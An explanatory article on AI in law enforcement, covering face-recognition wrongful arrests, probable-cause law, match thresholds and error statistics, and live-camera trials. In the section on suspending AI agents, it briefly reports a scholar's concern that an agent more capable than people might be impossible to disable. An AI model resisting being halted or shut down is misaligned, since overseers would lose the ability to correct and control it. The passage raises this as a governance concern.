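# Giving AI systems investigative or detention authority in law enforcement

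## What it means for a machine to hold police authority

Police forces, immigration agencies and prosecutors use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify faces, read number plates, sort evidence, draft reports and estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that one federal statute defines AI broadly enough to cover all these uses, as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives that people set. Investigative authority is the power to look into a person's affairs on behalf of the state, and detention authority is the power to hold that person. American law gives both powers to people, mainly police officers, prosecutors and judges. Software can still determine whom they investigate and jail, because they act on its output.

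### From a bank camera to a jail cell

A lawsuit in Kentucky shows how people and software can divide the work. On 30 August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, using a Texas driving licence. The teller thought the licence was fake and refused, and the man left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face. The rest is Alain Vizcay Osorio's account in his suit against Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, as reported in Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has so far ruled only on the written pleadings.

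Software partly determined who was named as a suspect. Kilmer ran a still from the footage through a face recognition program, which linked it to a police booking photograph and to a Facebook profile under the name "Yony Smith Npoles Charon". He accepted the match and concluded, for reasons not in the record, that the profile belonged to Osorio, the man in the booking photograph. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed.

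Kilmer alone decided to seek a warrant. In the criminal complaint he signed, he wrote that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and compared it with the video, and that the two men matched. A court issued an arrest warrant based on the complaint, without knowing that the tools were a face recognition program. Officers in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, on 9 January 2025. Kentucky then extradited him, and Boone County held him until he made bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. On 7 May prosecutors dropped the case for good, because he had shown that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

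Every decision with legal force in this story was a human one. The only thing that pointed to Osorio was a program's output.

### The legal standards and the error terms

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires government searches and seizures to be reasonable, which ordinarily means that officers need a warrant supported by probable cause. Probable cause, which is also required for an arrest, means facts that make it reasonable to believe a particular person committed a crime. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard that permits only a brief stop.

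Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* describes *United States v. Kyle*, a 2026 Oklahoma case about how long a traffic stop may last. A Tulsa County deputy stopped Malisa Kyle for driving too close to another vehicle, gave her a warning, then kept her waiting for a drug-detection dog. The government pointed to her rental car, nervousness, smoking and unusual travel plans. The judge found that these facts, even taken together, did not set her apart from innocent travellers, so the deputy had no reasonable suspicion to prolong the stop. Kyle admitted to having marijuana in the car, but only after the deputy told her he was detaining her. Facts that an officer learns during a detention cannot be used to justify it.

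An investigative lead is information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. Face matches are normally treated as leads. In a Cleveland murder case, Judge Richard McMonagle compared a match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause alone, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed his ruling. A tip or a face match may be correct, but someone has to check it before it is used to support an arrest.

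A false match links a face, plate or record to the wrong person. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, came up as a "93% match" for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant 300 miles away, as WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) recounts. This kind of search returns a list of possible matches from a database. Dillon's lawyers point out that if the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is a false match. The 93 per cent therefore measured how alike two images were, not the probability that Dillon was the man. Before acting, an officer needs to know the system's precision, which a similarity score does not provide. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so if 60 out of 100 alerts lead to the right person, precision is 60 per cent.

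A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or cause harm. Its errors are harder to expose than a false face match, which an alibi can disprove, as it did for Osorio. A person held because of a high score cannot show that he would have turned up for his hearing.

### Degrees of delegation

How much a machine decides is a matter of degree. At the low end, a system retrieves records, and the officer interprets them and decides what to do. Before stopping Kyle, the Tulsa deputy had searched two databases of plate-reader images and obtained more than 50 records of her car's location over about 30 days. He picked the car, interpreted the pattern and chose to follow her. A search can be intrusive even when the machine decides little. The judge held that this search also violated the Fourth Amendment because it reconstructed a month of a person's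 travel without a warrant.

A system that ranks or shortlists candidates also influences whom the officer looks at. In the Cleveland case, a regional data-sharing centre ran street-camera footage through Clearview AI, a commercial face search program, and got back eight photographs. Two were of Qeyeon Tolbert, who became the main suspect. The detectives' application for a search warrant did not mention that the program had also returned photographs of other people.

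At the next step, the system recommends an action, such as stopping a particular car. The closest example is the US Border Patrol, whose predictive policing units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police. Officers then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Cushing relays these findings from the news outlet 404 Media in *probable cause*, a collection of Techdirt posts. The example fits only loosely, because the tips come from a government unit rather than directly from a program.

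When a system acts unless a person objects, its decisions take effect even if nobody reviews them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, suggests that AI agents could, if authorised, watch camera feeds for traffic violations and issue citations. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. Suppose an agent drafts a citation and sends it after 24 hours unless an officer cancels it. If the officer is busy or off sick, the driver gets the citation. If the agent had only recommended the citation, it would not have been sent without the officer's approval.

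Without the 24 hours, the system would act alone. Kolt also imagines agents with discretion over which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Both traffic examples are hypothetical.

These degrees describe how a system is meant to work, but in use a program can move to a higher degree without anyone changing its code. The Florence software found similar photographs, and according to Osorio, the detective treated its result as if it were a recommendation to arrest.

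### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is the power to decide or act that a law or official rule grants. The Florence program had none, because under the police department's policy a face match gave officers guidance and could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a face recognition policy with much the same limit. Practical authority is the influence a system has because people act on its output without checking it, and a system with no formal authority can have a great deal of it.

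One way to gauge a system's practical authority is to remove its output and see what remains. The law uses a similar test for misleading warrants. An arrest warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest, unless the officer obtained it with statements he knew were false or misleading, or made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the remaining facts would not have amounted to probable cause. Judge S. Chad Meredith, who is hearing Osorio's suit, applied that test to Kilmer's complaint. Only the mention of investigative tools and the claim that the photographs matched connected Osorio to the bank. Everything else described the crime, so without the match the complaint contained no reason to arrest Osorio in particular.

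Judge Meredith let the suit proceed in November 2026, holding that a detective may not delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as finding "good reason" to think the warrant would have failed if Kilmer had given the full picture. He compared unquestioning trust in the software to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he acknowledged that the software is probably more reliable. He also left open the possibility that evidence could still put the detective in a better light.

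Police in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on face recognition. In September 2023, casino security stopped Jason Killinger because a face recognition system had matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger carried several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, called his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and identify him from his fingerprints. Jager came to suspect that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The licence should have corrected the match, but Jager took it as a sign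 of fraud. In a deposition in January 2026, he took full responsibility and testified that such an arrest required corroboration, of which there was none.

Police leaders dispute that matches carry this much weight. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, as saying he would probably kick out of his office anyone who offered him a face match as probable cause. Yet his office ran the searches that led to two of the at least 15 wrongful arrests the American Civil Liberties Union has counted since 2019. After one of them, Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume the match was the deciding factor, but according to Reason, the only other investigative step anyone has identified was a photo line-up. The line-up is weak corroboration because the software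 had selected Richardson for his resemblance to the man the witnesses had seen.

Waters's rule and his office's record can both be accurate, because a rule against relying on a match works only if someone later in the process knows there was one. The Cleveland detectives, like Kilmer, left face recognition out of their warrant application, and a judge who isn't told about a match can't discount it.

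### What "detaining" software means

In 2026 companies and lawmakers also began building ways to find and stop AI agents that cause harm. Detention here means halting the program or quarantining it, that is, cutting it off from networks, credentials and tools while keeping its records.

When the state jails a person, it takes away their liberty and must have legal grounds for doing so. AI agents lack legal personhood, as Kolt notes, so suspending one mainly affects the legal interests of its owner and users. The owner loses the use of a product, and customers may lose a service or work in progress. The closest constitutional idea is the seizure of property, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a meaningful interference with someone's possessory interests. If police suspended a company's agent, any Fourth Amendment complaint would belong to the company. The Amendment limits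 the government, so a company that suspends its own agent is not making a seizure in that sense.

Suspending an agent is also easier to reverse than jailing a person, because an operator can restart a program from saved records, but nobody can give a prisoner back his 86 days. Suspension is less effective in some respects, since any other copies of the agent keep running. Kolt lists harsher measures against agents that break the law, including confiscating their assets and destroying them, but doubts that these would be simple to use. Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, and an agent more capable than people might be impossible to disable. It is also unclear whether the threat would deter software whose motivations may differ markedly from those of humans or corporations.

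### From database searches to AI agents

Police used these tools well before the current AI boom. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida has since 2001 run the face search system that flagged Dillon. At the system's peak in 2021, more than 260 agencies could search its tens of millions of booking and driving-licence photographs, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Police forces also adopted plate readers, predictive policing models and video software that flags objects in recorded footage. These tools mostly gave officers a record, a name or a place to look.

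Language models can also draft police reports. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it shapes findings of probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. Mark43, whose software serves more than 300 public safety agencies, now sells one tool that drafts reports from dispatch records and body-camera footage and another that summarises cases for investigators. The company says dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating its AI features, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

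The same article describes "agentic policing" as a possible next step, in which a single system would draw on camera networks, body-camera footage and other data to generate leads and identify potential suspects. Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, objects in the article that this reverses the usual order of an investigation: "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards." The Osorio case suggests that a simple face search can already supply the answer first, though by his account nobody worked backwards to check it. Companies such as Mark43 and some police agencies reply that officers remain responsible for verifying and approving what the software generates.

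By late 2026 the United States still had no consistent national framework for police AI. California and Utah require disclosure when AI helps to write a police report, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Courts have been deciding the issue case by case. On 29 October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested a driver who, he reported, had been travelling at over 100 miles per hour and smelled of alcohol. At the end of his probable cause statement he disclosed that an AI tool from the company Truleo had assisted with it. Court Commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the driver because he could not tell how much of the narrative the AI had written, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The driver later faced charges anyway. The trooper failed to establish probable cause after disclosing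 his use of AI, whereas Kilmer, on Osorio's account, got his warrant without disclosing the software he had used. Such outcomes give officers little incentive to disclose, though concealment may lead to a lawsuit.

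## How face recognition puts a name to a stranger

The program that Detective Kilmer used in Florence performed retrospective face recognition, which means searching a database of known faces for the person in a stored image. Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* explains that a live system helps officers find someone they have already identified, such as a man with an outstanding warrant, while a retrospective search may give them a name when they have none. Both systems compare faces in the same way.

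### From a photograph to a score

In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes how a program compares the faces in two photographs. He works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition programs from developers around the world. The program first finds the face in each photograph and aligns it, so that tilted and upright heads can be compared. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a vector of numbers that describes its features. The program calculates a similarity score from the two templates and checks whether it reaches a threshold the system's owner has chosen.

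Real templates contain many more numbers, but three per face are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose the man in a CCTV still has the template (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and two people in the database have (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). Similarity is often measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The first person scores 0.98 and the second 0.32, so with a threshold of 0.9 the program returns only the first.

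Like Dillon's 93 per cent, a score of 0.98 measures likeness and is not a probability. Developers choose their own scales, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Some scales run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. The right threshold can also change between versions of a program.

### What moving the threshold does

A search can return the wrong person or miss someone who is in the database. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

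Essex Police, a British force, sets its threshold for an alert at 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. On 19 October 2024, its cameras in Southend scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and produced five alerts, one of them wrong. The force later ran the same footage at 40, and nine people triggered alerts, according to its own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). They were the original five and four more who looked like people on the watchlist, though the images were not conclusive. At 55, all four had probably walked past without an alert.

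The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the same software at several thresholds. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, concluded from its results that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 per cent and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23 per cent. He doubted this was worth it. The gain in identifications is the larger percentage, but it applies only to the few people on the watchlist, while the rise in false alarms applies to everyone else in the street.

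### Searching a database for an unknown face

According to NIST, police have traditionally run retrospective searches with no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight with the highest scores, however low those scores are. The person in the image will usually be among the eight if he is in the database, unless the photograph is poor or his face has aged. If he is not in the database, all eight are false matches, as Dillon's lawyers argued. Low scores may be a sign of this, but not a reliable one. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came top with a score so low that it could equally have belonged to a false match.

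Some systems do apply a threshold. Grother illustrates Clearview AI's program with a search that returns nothing at a threshold of 45. If the user lowers the threshold to 42, the same evidence produces two leads.

Even with a threshold, a large database produces lookalikes. The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. Multiplying it by the size of the database gives the number of lookalikes to expect:

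expected lookalikes = false match rate × number of photographs

With a false match rate of one in a million and 10 million photographs, a search should return about 10 lookalikes, even if the culprit has never had his photograph in the database. The chance of getting no lookalike at all is about 1 in 22,000. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, officers have roughly 11 names, and the precision is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. A stricter threshold changes the result a great deal:

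| False match rate | Expected lookalikes in 10 million photographs | Chance of at least one | Precision if the program also finds the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

If the culprit is not in the database, precision is zero in every row, and officers seldom know beforehand whether he is.

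The false match rate also differs between groups of people. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons and men once in 10 million. A thousand searches for women who are not in the database would produce about 200 false matches, compared with about 8 for the same number of searches for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the photographs.

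The formula assumes that a program compares the new face with every photograph separately. Most do, but according to NIST a significant minority work differently. Some adjust each score based on the other faces in the database, and others build an index to avoid making every comparison. A few of these keep their false alarm rate roughly level as the database grows. The only way to learn the error rate of such programs is to run large searches and count the errors.

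British police make more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, according to Home Office figures reported by Eurasia Review. That count doesn't show how many searches produced the right name, and at least one went badly wrong. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that officers arrested a man over a break-in 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with someone else of South Asian heritage.

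### What NIST's tests measure

NIST knows the correct answer to every search it runs, so it can count misses as well as false matches, which police can rarely do. NIST's leaderboard compares programs' miss rates at a setting where three in 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the database return a match anyway, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. By the formula above, that means about one false match in 4 billion comparisons when the database holds 12 million people.

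The best programs do very well on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs from the companies that sell them. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate, 0.07 per cent, in a NIST test on 12 million police booking photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned rival, announced that it now ranked first on that test. It also claimed to have cut its errors on a NIST set of visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

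Grother says that face search will succeed every time if the program is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is unmanipulated and reasonably clear. For a demonstration in 2026, he put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people. Programs found him from photographs in which his face was in shadow or turned 90 degrees from the camera. With a few pictures, nearly all the programs failed.

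Old software does much worse. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken several years apart. Programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, but two from 2014 failed to match them. An agency that has not updated its system cannot rely on the current test results.

Blur, bad lighting and ageing mostly cause misses. Very low resolution can also cause false matches. When Grother shrank a face to 32 by 24 pixels, the smaller image scored highly against a different person. Identical twins remain a problem even in good photographs.

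Accuracy depends on a person's age in the stored photograph and how much they have aged since. Grother gives results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm searching photographs of 1.6 million people taken as they entered a country. When the stored photograph showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men. It was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60, and outside the teenage years it recognised men more easily than women.

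A 2019 NIST study of 18.27 million images was the first to measure how race and sex affect errors in one-to-many searches. Its main result was that groups differed far more in their rates of false matches than of misses. The 2025 material shows the same pattern, with more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. One algorithm, set to a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, falsely matched young Polish men with each other in about one in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72.

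Some developers have nearly closed these gaps. In NIST's searches, one algorithm returned a wrong person for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, partly because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Because a system normally applies one threshold to everyone, NIST recommends setting it for whichever group has the most false matches.

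NIST's demographic tests use visa and border photographs, with country of birth standing in for ethnicity. Critics object that these photographs are too good to represent images from street cameras. NIST replies that large differences in false matches between groups appear even in good photographs, so bad cameras cannot be the whole cause. It blames training data that lack diversity and developers who have not trained their programs to equalise false matches. Whether poor images widen or narrow the gaps depends on the algorithm, and nobody has fully measured this.

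### Checking a crowd against a watchlist

Western Australia's police tried live face recognition for five months in 2026, using cameras on or near a marked van. Their alert list held about 4,000 people, including people with outstanding warrants, registered sex offenders and missing people. When a face scored above the threshold, officers compared the images and decided whether to approach the person. An alert alone gave them no power to arrest anyone. The software immediately deleted everyone else's data.

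In 100 deployments the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them wrong, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.1 per cent. Interim figures were similar, with 8 wrong alerts out of 209 from over 905,000 faces, or 0.0009 per cent of faces and 3.8 per cent of alerts.

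Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Someone walking past the van has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being picked out by mistake, while an alert that reaches an officer has about a 1 in 32 chance of being wrong.

The short list helps explain why so few alerts were wrong. Checking 1.38 million faces against about 4,000 people takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so the system made roughly one false match per 600 million comparisons. At that rate, searching 10 million photographs for someone who isn't in them would return a lookalike about once in 60 searches. But a detective with a blurred still may not be able to set the threshold for a match that high, because even the correct photograph might not reach it.

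Precision also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, even when the software and its threshold stay the same. The NPL found that with a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, the Essex software identified 89 per cent of listed people and wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of everyone else. At that rate, 57,000 unlisted people walking past would produce about 10 false alerts. If 100 listed people also walked past, the system would correctly flag 89 of them, and precision would be 90 per cent. If only 10 did, it would flag about 9, and precision would fall to 47 per cent.

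A similar effect probably occurred at the Perth Royal Show, where the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate, one or two of those alerts, or about 10 per cent, would have been wrong.

The trial led to 122 arrests, and officers also spoke to 146 registered sex offenders. Officers discover a wrong alert when they speak to the person, but the trial cannot measure how many people on the list passed the cameras without setting off an alert, because officers have no way of noticing them.

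### Why Essex stopped its cameras

Between August 2024 and February 2026, Essex Police scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. The system produced 350 alerts, and the force recorded 120 arrests. It recorded 4 of the alerts as false, or about 1 per cent, a lower share than in Western Australia.

Jennings explains each false alert. The one in Southend came from a thumbnail that someone had uploaded instead of the original photograph, which fits Grother's finding about low resolution. The other three came within nine days in August 2025. One involved a tiny image file that the system should have rejected, and another scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The last involved a side-on photograph of a missing child. The file was large, the person whom officers stopped looked very similar, and the score was 75.46.

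Essex paused its deployments on 26 August 2025 and raised the minimum size of face that the software would accept. The new minimum should prevent errors like the one involving the thumbnail, but it is less likely to prevent errors like the one involving the missing child. Raising the threshold would not help much either, because the NPL found that the share of listed people the software identified fell rapidly as the threshold rose from 60.

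Bias led to another pause. In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. The researchers knew who was on the watchlist, so they could count how many of those people the system missed. Wilding and Booth report that it identified only about half of them. It was more likely to identify men than women, and Black people than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 White people on the watchlist walked past, the system would correctly identify about 10 more of the Black people, so White offenders are more likely to go unnoticed.

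The evidence on false matches is weaker. There were only six, but four involved Black people, who made up about a quarter of the sample. If errors were random with respect to race, four or more of the six would involve Black people less than 4 per cent of the time. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge report's description of this evidence as "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right for six errors. Jennings summarises the results as showing no disparity in incorrect identifications.

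The NPL judged the same software more favourably. It replayed footage from 2022 deployments in London and South Wales and found no statistically significant bias at a threshold of 55, but did find some at 50 and below. Black men were still the most likely to be correctly matched and White men the least. This difference may be real even though it was not statistically significant, and the Chelmsford finding that the system identified Black people more often than others makes that more likely.

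The cameras also missed a larger share of listed people in Chelmsford, about half, than in the NPL's test with a watchlist of 18,000, where they missed 11 per cent. Conditions may explain some of the gap, since even within the NPL's footage the system identified 93 per cent of listed people at Piccadilly Circus and 84 per cent at Oxford Circus. A force therefore cannot assume that a laboratory's miss rate will apply on its own streets.

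After the Cambridge results, Essex asked its supplier to reduce the bias and sought further academic advice. By March 2026 it said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could start again.

The Home Office recorded no false alerts when it used live face recognition for immigration enforcement at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. But the cameras scanned only about 7,500 faces, so the result is compatible with a true false-alert rate as high as 1 in 2,500. At that rate, a trial as large as Western Australia's would produce hundreds of false alerts.

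The official case for live face recognition is based mostly on arrests. The Home Office credits cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes including rape and burglary. Some of those people might have been arrested anyway, and the total doesn't measure how many people the cameras missed or whether crime fell. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, says a Cambridge study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after the Essex deployments. With 76 deployments in about 18 months, a small effect would be hard to detect, so the finding is evidence against a large reduction in crime but does not rule out a modest one.

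## From a computer alert to an arrest

When a street camera system misidentifies someone, the officer who stops him can discover the mistake on the spot, but a detective who gets a wrong name from a database search may not meet the person until after the arrest. Before the arrest, the detective shows a witness a line-up that includes the suspect's photograph, then writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the evidence. If a judge thinks the affidavit shows probable cause, the judge signs an arrest warrant. If the suspect lives in another state, officers there arrest him and hold him for extradition, the formal handover between states.

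### How a 93 per cent match became a warrant

Robert Dillon's case has an unusually full public record because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers on his behalf. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives only Dillon's side, but it quotes the detective's notes, the warrant and the witness's statement.

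Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, who led the investigation, sent neighbouring forces pictures, apparently these phone photographs. On 15 December James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied that a face recognition program had found a 93 per cent match to Dillon. According to the complaint, Walters did not warn O'Connell that the match was only a lead or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned.

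O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was convinced Dillon was the man. The investigation file has no record of the call.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. The manager had been too busy on the night to follow what the man was saying to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. Two days later an analyst searched the county's plate-reader records for the day of the incident and the days on either side, and found no record of either of Dillon's cars.

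The file then has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when O'Connell applied for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93 per cent match and said that the manager had picked the same man. It left out the plate search, Dillon's denial and his scar. It also left out the manager's remark that the culprit was a regular, which made Dillon an unlikely suspect because he lived 300 miles away. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

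The plate search was weak evidence, since Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. The manager's remark was stronger evidence, and it also gave O'Connell a way to find the real culprit. According to the complaint, O'Connell neither looked for the man in older footage nor asked McDonald's who had placed the mobile order the man seems to have collected.

His department's policy called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity. But it did not specify what evidence that determination required. The ACLU argues that an officer could easily think a line-up was enough.

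### Why a line-up repeats the software's mistake

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The line-up is fair if an innocent suspect would look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who guesses would then pick him from six photographs about one time in six.

A face search undermines this test because it returns the people in a database who look most like the person in the footage. The Florida database held more than 38 million images in 2022, so even a wrong result is likely to be a close lookalike. Police then choose fillers who resemble the lookalike rather than the culprit. The lookalike will usually look more like the person the witness remembers than the other five do. If she picks him, it is because of the same resemblance that produced the false match.

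A witness's identification is much weaker evidence when innocent suspects look like the culprit, as these invented figures illustrate. Suppose a search produces 11 names, including the culprit's, and police put one of the 11 in a line-up. The odds that he is the culprit are 1 to 10, a probability of 9 per cent. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 5 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by 12 (60 divided by 5) and raises the probability of guilt to 55 per cent. If they pick an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 13 per cent, though the witness may be just as confident.

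A line-up after a face search can still be useful, because a witness who rejects the lookalike found by the search gives police good reason to doubt the match. An identification is much weaker evidence that the match is correct. In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU had counted by July 2026, a witness picked the false match from a set of photographs.

An officer who compares the photographs himself faces the same problem. The complaint says this happened to Nijeer Parks, whom police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested in 2019. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi police could have checked.

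### Jalil Richardson's 86 days

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, then learned that it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match, Reason reports. Investigators then showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. Two witnesses who see the same lookalike are likely to make the same mistake, so the second adds less certainty than a second witness normally would.

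Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles from Jacksonville. The distance was a reason to find out where he had been that day, though it didn't prove his innocence, since a car thief could have made the trip. Time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville, and his employer could have told detectives this before they sought a warrant.

After his arrest, Richardson spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

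Extradition offers little protection against this kind of mistake. The US Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978) that once a governor has granted extradition, courts in that state may not reconsider probable cause. They may ask whether the papers are in order, whether the other state has charged the prisoner, whether he is the person named, and whether he is a fugitive. The identity check would not help a man in Richardson's position, because he is the person named and the mistake is in the evidence that led to the warrant.

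### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police decided not to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (2026), which draws on Fox News's account of her lawsuit.

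Fargo police had the same match and acted on it. Their detective looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, then wrote that she appeared to be the suspect based on her features, build and hair. This account comes from a report by the television station WDAY, reposted by a forum user called rainwall. According to the lawsuit, the two women looked different, and Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the bank footage did not have.

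FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* (2026) reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his detectives had also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance images as well as the photograph on the card. The match showed only that Lipps resembled that photograph. A fraudster can put anyone's photograph on a fake card, so even a correct match would not have shown who used it.

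US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. Accounts of her time in custody vary. Gall (2026), a local radio reporter, says more than five months, while Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, says six. Lipps's complaint also describes six months, but it dates her release to Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest, or a little over five months. She spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail and 55 in North Dakota's custody.

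The facial-recognition match may not account for all of the 108 days Lipps was held in Tennessee. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of that detention also involved unrelated probation violations. FindLaw attributes the long wait to her attempt to contest extradition. Neither explanation applies to the weeks she was held in North Dakota, where the court set bail at $100,000.

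The case ended because her bank records showed that she had been buying things in Tennessee when the thefts took place. Police interviewed her for the first time only after her lawyer discovered this, Gall reports, and she was free a few days later. Detectives could have asked for those records before they sought a warrant. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told the television network A&E that police also had the thief's fingerprints and DNA.

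Fargo police have since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and tightened their oversight of face recognition leads. The extra oversight addresses the mistake more directly, because West Fargo's police had judged the match correctly.

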